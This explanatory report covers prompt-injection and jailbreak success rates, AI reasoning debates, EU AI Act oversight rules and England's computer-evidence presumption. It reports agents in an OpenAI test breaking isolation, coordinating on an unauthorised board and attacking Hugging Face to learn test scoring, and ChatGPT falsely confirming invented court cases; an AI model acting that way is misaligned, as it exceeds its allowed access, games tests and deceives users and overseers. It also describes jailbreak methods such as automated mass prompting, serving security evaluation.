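Success rates for prompt injection fell during 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Some of the improvement came from safeguards added around the model. When Anthropic attacked its own browser agent, with up to 100 attempts in each test environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, compared with 1.4% when improved safeguards were added.

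The fall has continued in 2026. The table shows results from tests in which Claude models operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the others come from the system card, a safety document, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts |
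|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 50% (7 of 14) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5% | 7% (1 of 14) |

Anthropic may have changed the test between the first row and the others, but the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 comes from one comparison.

The same system card reports results on 1,130 attacks from a later competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. All of them had worked well across many models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without additional safeguards, while its rivals' models may have had theirs switched on.

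Outsiders can't easily make a fairer comparison, because companies publish such different figures. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, based on known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A very low attack success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes how attackers who adapt to a defence can get past published protections, and Dziemian and colleagues note that some of those protections had reported a success rate of 0%. In a coding test in February 2026, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. In the coding test that Anthropic published with Opus 5, 7% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning and 17% without. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios probably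 explain the higher rates better than a decline in the model's resistance to attack.

### How a model can be rarely fooled and always breakable

An attacker who fails can try again, so the success rate of one attempt is only part of the picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A defence that stops 99% of attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries. The table gives the chance of at least one failure for stronger and weaker defences.

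| Attempts | Stops 90% | Stops 99% | Stops 99.9% | Stops 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |

People can fairly describe a model that stops 99% of tricks as either hard to fool or breakable, depending on how many times they try. A single attempt will usually fail, but software that makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get through. If the defence becomes ten times better, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Those extra attempts may take a person weeks but a computer only minutes.

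Real attempts aren't independent, and for a fixed set of attacks the formula usually predicts too many failures. In Gray Swan tests that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports, a single strong attack broke Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would have succeeded at least once in 38% of cases with ten tries and in 99% with 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. (That 63% matches the figure for a 99% defence only by coincidence.)

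The gap arises because failures cluster in a model's weak spots, so repeated attempts may achieve nothing in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. In the screen-based test, attackers made 2,800 attempts against Claude Opus 5, and 0.54% of them, or about 15, succeeded. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. Successes in the coding test were also clustered, but less so. If the 0.56% success rate had been the same in every scenario, attackers would have broken about 27 of the 40 at least once, but they broke only 13.

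Attackers who learn from each failed attempt can do better than the formula predicts. Attackers may also do worse in practice. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely and that criminals usually can't see the system they are attacking.

Attackers can avoid some of that risk by spreading their attempts over many targets. An attacker can write one injection, put it on a popular web page, and have it tried on every agent that reads the page. If each user has a 99.99% chance of being safe and a million agents read the page, about 100 agents will still follow the injection.

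### How much effort a jailbreak takes

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who has to get past the model's refusal training and any filters around it. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests, so whoever finds one can reuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort required has changed. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse in one leading system. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

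Progress on this measure is uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI often found it much easier to get forbidden answers on other subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to protect, because a user can cheaply remove the training that makes them refuse and switch off any filters. For systems like these, the belief that almost anyone could get past the rules is nearly right.

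More capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a test of graduate-level science with their resistance to attacks, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Dziemian and colleagues got nearly the same result in the 2026 competition, where the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The effort a company puts into its defences seems to matter more.

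Expert attackers were still succeeding in 2026. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI later spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for testing, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

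The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes how four of AISI's experts asked a chatbot for instructions on making a biological weapon, and it refused. They then used software to send thousands of prompts until it gave a detailed answer. A person typing questions by hand would probably have kept getting refusals and concluded that the safeguards worked.

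In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to measure this effort by testing four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, covering weapons and cybercrime. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

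*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found 448 on Grok and 249 on Gemini, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Someone refused by one chatbot can switch to another, so the protection that the most resistant models give the public is limited by the least resistant model capable of the same harm.

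The two models that held in FAR.AI's tests may still be breakable, since FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks and describes its standard as a minimum. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the release of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks it learned about, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The two results are consistent if GPT-5.6 Sol resists publicly known attacks but not new ones that a skilled team can devise.

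OpenAI says its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests seem to measure refusals by the model itself, but an attacker also has to get past the product's other protections, including software that looks for signs of misuse. If the model stopped 91.5% of attempts and an independent filter stopped 90% of the rest (an invented figure), less than 1% would succeed. The filter helps less when the same unusual wording gets past both it and the model.

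### Whether anyone can fully solve prompt injection

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection. He calls models "inherently confusable" because they have no built-in separation between data and instructions, and he advises organisations to plan for some attacks to succeed. He also warns them about any product marketed as a complete fix.

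OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic calls preventing it one of the company's highest priorities and responds to pessimists mainly by pointing to falling attack success rates. With Claude Opus 5, attacks on its browser agent had a 0% success rate across 129 test scenarios.

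That result is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the problem is solved. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no failures about one time in 20. Attackers also don't choose their scenarios at random. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and attacks still succeeded against the same model in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios when attackers had 200 attempts at each.

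The disagreement over whether prompt injection can be solved is partly about what "solved" means. A parameterised query blocks SQL injection whatever the attacker types, and nobody has an equivalent guarantee for language models. But banks can tolerate some card fraud if losses are low enough, and prompt injection could become manageable in the same way for many uses. Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, an attacker could still mislead it by planting a page with false information.

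The more dependable protection is to limit what a deceived agent can do. David C recommends ordinary software rules that the model cannot override, and repeats the principle that when a model processes text from some party, its permissions should drop to the level that party has. An agent that reads a hotel's web page should then be unable to send anyone the traveller's passport number, even if an injection fools the model, because the hotel has no right to that number.

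Such limits make an agent less useful. If a traveller wants an agent to read hotel pages, choose a room and book it, the agent has to act on what it has read, and booking may require the traveller's passport number. Software can ask the traveller to approve that step, but someone who gets many such requests may start approving them without looking. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

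## How the two beliefs are used in arguments about AI risk

People who believe AI is easily fooled often conclude that there is no reason to fear it. People who believe it knows everything may conclude that it should make important decisions, or that nobody could resist it. Others accept a milder form of both beliefs and worry about what a capable but gullible agent could do with access to a bank account. Few of the best-known writers on AI make the crude versions of these arguments, and those who seem to make them often reach a different conclusion.

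### From simple mistakes to harmlessness

The argument that AI is too foolish to be dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI fails tricks that people find easy.
2. A system that fails easy tricks isn't capable of much.
3. A system that isn't capable of much can't do serious harm.
4. Fears about AI are therefore overblown.

The claim that AI fails easy tricks is still partly true. Many famous screenshots of these failures are out of date, but people keep finding new trick questions that recent models get wrong. It is a mistake to infer from these failures that AI isn't capable of much. That inference works when judging a person, but a model's abilities are uneven, so a silly answer is weak evidence about what else it can do.

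A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much AI agents can do. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its own agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later, according to its incident report. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

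In the same month, leading models in Li and colleagues' tests often recommended walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have run on different models, so the same system may not have done both. A large group of agents making many attempts can also achieve more than a single chatbot answering one question. Still, anyone who judged AI in July 2026 by the tyre question would have badly underestimated what it could do.

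The premise that only capable systems can do serious harm is also false, because people can die when they rely on a broken smoke alarm.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come fairly close to the view that AI isn't capable of much. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that language models produce plausible text without understanding it, and that predictions of machines wiping out humanity are another form of hype. They still consider AI harmful, and think these predictions distract people from harms that are already happening, such as surveillance and damage to workers' jobs. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can attack a company even though philosophers still disagree about whether such agents understand anything.

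The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also sceptical of catastrophe, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI's abilities may improve quickly but expect its effects on society to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Evidence that companies were quickly giving AI agents wide access to important systems would weaken this argument, but a model that solved every riddle would not.

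### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became the best-known evidence that AI only appears to reason. The paper tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step. The most famous is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

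On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds solved almost none of the hardest ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time but began to fail at eight disks.

Two other findings made the result more surprising. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. And when Shojaee and colleagues included the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow the steps, they still failed at about the same difficulty. The researchers concluded that current models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, but acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow range of reasoning tasks.

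Some press coverage was less cautious. ITPro called the paper "a huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd", and Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles* described models "getting stumped by simple children's games". Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* was more measured, reporting that models could reason "up to a point" and that the paper had drawn several rebuttals. The programmer and blogger Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, because its title appealed to people who already considered language models over-hyped junk.

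The phrase "children's games" is misleading. A child can solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, but the eight-disk version requires 255 legal moves in a row, and many adults make mistakes.

#### What the critics got right

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, according to Lawsen. It identified a serious error in another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three people. The Apple researchers tested larger groups with that boat and counted the models' failure to solve these impossible puzzles as a failure of reasoning.

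*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test using only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, because those versions allow very few solutions. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

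Lawsen was less convincing about the Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen argued that models had stopped because the answers were too long, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the solution to 12 disks, but not 13. Yet most models were already failing with fewer than nine disks, and the solution to eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this discrepancy and suggested that the models stopped because they misjudged how much room they had.

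Later tests count against that explanation. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a set number of moves at a time, it still began to struggle at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) allowed 30,000 tokens for each solution and found that no answer reached that limit.

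Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take over 300,000 tokens to write out. The models may have remembered the program, since many versions are online, but a user who needed the puzzle solved would still have had a working solution.

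#### What a sudden collapse proves

Small errors can cause a sudden drop in accuracy that looks like a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting *L* moves right in a row is *p*ᴸ. The table shows this chance for a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
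| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model in this example is as reliable on the last move as on the first. Its results fall sharply as disks are added because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to make a mistake.

Real errors aren't independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a formula of this kind fits models' results badly. They suggest that tiny errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Once the accumulated error crosses a threshold, the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, which is related to the rate of these tiny errors, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to

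accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

where *c* is the length of the task. If *r* is 0.0001 (an invented value), accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for 100, 22% for 200 and 6% for 400. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the length, that entire fall would take just three more disks.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of repetitive task, using about 200,000 prompts and three models. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, so his employer has an interest in the more flattering explanation of the models' errors. Still, the formula shows that a collapse in a model's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean its reasoning has collapsed.

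Newer models show the same pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy still fell abruptly beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%. They interpret abrupt falls as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But they also show that a constant chance of error on each move would cause a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, so an abrupt fall can't show which explanation is right.

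Other researchers got around the problem by changing the system instead of the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by splitting the task into single moves and having model calls vote on each one. Without such checks, even a model that got 99.9999% of its moves right would complete the puzzle with no errors only about 35% of the time. A test of one model writing one long answer can therefore greatly underestimate what a system built from similar models can do.

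#### What Marcus concluded

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, welcomed Apple's paper. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, he called it embarrassing that language models couldn't reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi. He considered it very unlikely that models like Claude or o3 would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training data but tend to fail on cases unlike it.

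Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that reliable calculation is what computers are for. He expected language models to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing. He also warned that when a model passes an easy test, people may wrongly conclude that it has a general solution. The belief that AI is all-knowing rests on the same mistake of treating success on a few questions as proof of much wider ability.

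Marcus takes nearly the opposite view of risk from people who argue that AI is too foolish to be dangerous. He doubts that anyone can make AI safe without making it reliable, and he would not trust unreliable systems with global infrastructure. Readers who quote him to show that AI is harmless are using his evidence to support a conclusion he does not share.

### From superior knowledge to authority

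The belief that AI knows more than people do supports two very different conclusions. One is that AI should take over important decisions, which follows if whoever knows most should decide. The other is that people have no hope of resisting an AI that acts against them, which assumes that whoever knows most always wins.

Technology executives have encouraged the belief that AI knows more than people. In *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, Marcus recalls Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5 could do anything a PhD student could. Marcus says neither proved true. Whether he is right about Musk's guess depends partly on what "smarter" means. The best models probably have broader knowledge than any single person, but some still guess when they should say they don't know.

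The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of the argument for deferring to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that if a future machine's beliefs were more likely to be true than people's on most subjects, people should defer to its opinions whenever they could. Bostrom was writing about a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human, so his argument does not support deferring to a chatbot that makes up facts such as people's birthdays.

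Even a machine with perfect knowledge of the facts would not settle every decision. It might know the exact survival rates for two cancer treatments, but the better treatment also depends on how the patient weighs extra months of life against side effects. The machine could ask the patient, but its advice would then rest partly on the patient's judgement.

Few people seem to accept the argument for putting AI in charge, at least in medicine. Hardly anyone in Quinnipiac's poll wanted AI to read scans alone, even if it were more accurate. People more often hand decisions to AI without meaning to, by accepting an answer they don't have time to check.

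Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case that nobody could resist a superior machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more intelligent than humanity, built with anything like current methods, would wipe people out. Their argument is about future systems and their goals, so it doesn't depend on today's chatbots being right about everything.

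The superhuman Go program KataGo lost to attackers that played Go poorly, which partly contradicts the idea that the more capable side always wins. But the attackers had trained against a copy of KataGo that couldn't learn from its defeats or change the rules of the contest. A system that could do either would be much harder to exploit. KataGo's losses are therefore good evidence that a superhuman system can have serious blind spots, but weak evidence that people could rely on finding them in time.

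Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally that intelligence is not the same as power. A system's power also depends on what people allow it to control, and they think ordinary measures such as monitoring and restricted access can keep AI under human control. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a sufficiently intelligent system could get around those measures. The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to both views. Hundreds of agents got past limits that OpenAI had meant to hold, but OpenAI then moved to contain them.

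### Capable, easily misled and connected to other systems

A more modest argument says that AI is dangerous because it is both capable and possible to mislead:

1. AI agents can do skilled work using tools.
2. Outsiders can sometimes mislead them.
3. People are giving them access to money, files and computer systems.
4. Someone who misleads an agent can therefore misuse its skills and its access.

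This argument requires only a weak form of each popular belief. The agent has to be skilled enough to cause damage, but not all-knowing, and an attacker has to succeed only occasionally. Even an agent that is hard to fool would still be a risk if a professional could trick it once in a thousand attempts.

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes much the same argument about prompt injection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents increase the risk from AI's errors because they act on their own, giving people less chance to step in before an error does harm. Marcus's point about reliability leads to a similar worry, although he is less impressed by what the systems can do.

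An AI system's access can matter more than how easily it is fooled. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers mislead a simple chatbot in 10% of attempts, and each success does $1 of damage. They mislead an agent with access to a company's bank account in only 0.1% of attempts, but each success does $10,000 of damage. The average damage per attempt is 10 cents for the chatbot and $10 for the agent, which is a hundred times as much even though the agent is fooled a hundredth as often.

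The danger will shrink if success rates for prompt injection fall faster than agents' access grows. Those rates have fallen sharply in Anthropic's tests, but more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack, so a company could release a more skilled agent that is just as easy to mislead as the old one.

Another reply is that organisations can limit what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve payments. Someone can accept both this reply and the whole argument, because the argument is that the risk comes from the agent's access rather than from the model. The disagreement is then about whether companies will tolerate the inconvenience.

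The argument also leaves out some dangers. In METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents attacked while trying to work out how their test was scored, not because an outsider had deceived them. An agent that can't be misled could still do something its owner never authorised. Limiting an agent's access helps against both deception and unauthorised actions, provided the agent can't break through the limits.

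### Whether the beliefs affect opinion on regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a probability survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little".

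People who expected AI to do more harm were more likely to want regulation. Of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country over the next ten years, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equal amounts of good and harm and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

This correlation has several possible explanations. Pessimism about AI may lead people to want regulation. People who distrust large companies may also be more likely to expect harm and favour regulation, whatever they think of AI itself. People can also expect AI to do harm without believing that it is gullible or all-knowing. They might expect harm because a chatbot gives bad medical advice, or because AI will do office work well enough to replace people.

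Many people who want regulation doubt that the government can provide it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* cites Pew Research Center's 2026 findings that 67% of adults had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop it responsibly. If the Pew and Annenberg figures are both accurate, at least 32% of Americans think the government has done too little and also have little or no confidence that it could regulate AI effectively.

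Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more AI regulation in the Annenberg poll, although they had been less likely to trust the government to regulate AI a year earlier. In a March 2025 Pew survey that The Next Web cites, 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Republicans. One plausible reason is that people judged the administration in office when asked about trust, but the need for rules when asked about regulation.

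Opinion on policy can also change when a question mentions trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* describes an online survey of 2,036 people in January and February 2026. Support for international cooperation on AI was 47%, but fell to 34% if it required the United States to give up some control. Respondents trusted independent experts and nonprofits to set rules more than they trusted politicians or technology companies. Fathom, which was behind the survey, is itself a nonprofit that works on AI governance, so that finding suits its interests.

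None of these polls measured or varied the belief that AI is foolish or all-knowing, so they can't show whether either belief changes people's views on regulation. The experiment by Hou and colleagues comes closer, since people who read articles about AI's dangers ended up with a worse view of its effect on society. But those articles changed how dangerous AI seemed, rather than how capable or gullible, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either belief.

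A direct test would randomly assign people to see an AI either fail the car-wash question or solve expert problems, and then ask them about regulation. The result is hard to predict because each demonstration could push people either way. Those who see AI fail may decide that it is too limited to need special laws, or that hospitals should not use it without them. Those who see it succeed may want strict controls on such a powerful technology, or may trust it to work without them. An average effect close to zero could therefore hide large changes of opinion in opposite directions.

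## How courts, regulators and institutions treat AI output

Any rule about AI output rests on assumptions about how often the output is right and who will notice when it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act assumes that AI makes mistakes and that people trust it too much. English criminal law presumes that computers work correctly. Some scientific publishers treat a chatbot as a store of other people's text. These assumptions determine who has to check an answer and who is held responsible if nobody does.

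### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help officials assess visa applications or employers choose staff. These duties should protect a traveller whose visa application an AI helps to assess, but they offer little protection to one who asks ChatGPT about visas.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to supply the systems in a form that people can oversee. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police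 and border authorities.

Knowing about automation bias doesn't prevent it. The London students who used Copilot knew that chatbots invent facts, yet were usually satisfied by any answer with a link. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that by focusing on providers, the Act neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. An official with three minutes for each visa application will probably follow the AI's recommendation whatever warnings are in the manual, and the provider doesn't set the official's workload. However, the Act also requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to choose overseers with suitable training and authority.

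It is also hard to tell whether an organisation has complied with human oversight rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, with experiments, which are expensive and depend on the setting. An inspector using a checklist could confirm that the manual has a paragraph on automation bias, while an experiment could measure the oversight itself by inserting known errors into officials' work and counting how many they catch.

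According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour, including data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data, and adversarial examples. The accuracy and resistance requirements correspond roughly to average-case and worst-case robustness, respectively.

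Article 15 doesn't require perfection on either measure, which is realistic, since nobody can guarantee that a language model will resist every attack. But a stated accuracy figure can mislead an overseer. A figure of 95% doesn't show whether the system signals doubt in the 5% of cases it gets wrong, or how often a determined attacker succeeds.

Articles 14 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and visa decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For some of those products, the European Commission can limit the duties where other EU law gives equal protection. The wording of Article 14 has not changed.

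The Omnibus changed Article 4, which concerns AI literacy and already applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. The original required organisations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. The European Union explained that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small companies, and didn't suit every organisation. A company could therefore comply by running a course even if its staff learn very little from it.

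### England's presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes the presumption in simple terms as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

The earlier rule, section 69 of a 1984 Act, instead required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, and the presumption replaced it in 2000. The Law Gazette describes the change as a victory for the Post Office, whose prosecutions could fail under the old rule if the evidence did not meet the technical requirements.

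The Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is a rise from about eight a year to more than 50. The rise did not prove that the software was faulty, since better software might have caught more thieves, but it was a reason to check. Horizon turned out to be faulty, and Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

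Even a computer that is nearly always right can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose, using invented figures, that software checks 10,000 branches, of which 50 have a thief. It detects all 50 thefts but also reports a false shortfall at 100 honest branches. The software is correct for 99% of branches, but two-thirds of the shortfalls it reports are false. Prosecutors see only the 150 branches with reported shortfalls, so a court can infer very little about a particular defendant from the 99% figure.

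In a January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argued that changing the presumption would not stop someone from misleading a court. This is true, but the presumption made hiding evidence more effective, because sub-postmasters had to produce evidence of a fault while the Post Office and the company that built Horizon held the records that could have shown one.

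The presumption fits AI even less well than it fitted accounting software. Probable Futures, an academic project, told the ministry that it was outdated for systems whose outputs are only probable. Its examples included AI that identifies suspects and generative AI that writes witness statements and crime reports. If a language model adds an invented detail to a witness statement, the computer may have worked exactly as designed, so proving that it was "operating correctly" would not show whether the detail is true.

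The ministry proposed that any reform cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. If section 69 returned unchanged, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone was working before showing a jury a text message. The ministry stopped taking submissions in April 2025 and promised to summarise them "in due course".

Members of the House of Lords have tried to move faster. Baroness Kidron proposed overturning the presumption on computer evidence in both civil and criminal law through a data bill, according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti introduced another amendment on computer evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported the amendment in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), arguing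 that the spread of AI and deepfakes made it more important. That month, GRIP reported in *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* that Lord Stockwood, a minister, had said work was under way to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion".

The presumption was still in place when the Lords debated it again on 10 March. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish asked the minister to pursue the matter through the rules of procedure for criminal and civil courts, but complained that this left an "absurdity" in the law. Another speech that day, also in Parallel Parliament, described a letter in which the minister had compared other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict authentication process. The speaker pointed out that criminal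 justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

### Invented citations in court

Judges have been much less trusting when lawyers rely on AI. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and filed a document citing court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz later told the judge he had believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He had assumed it was a kind of super search engine. When he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases.

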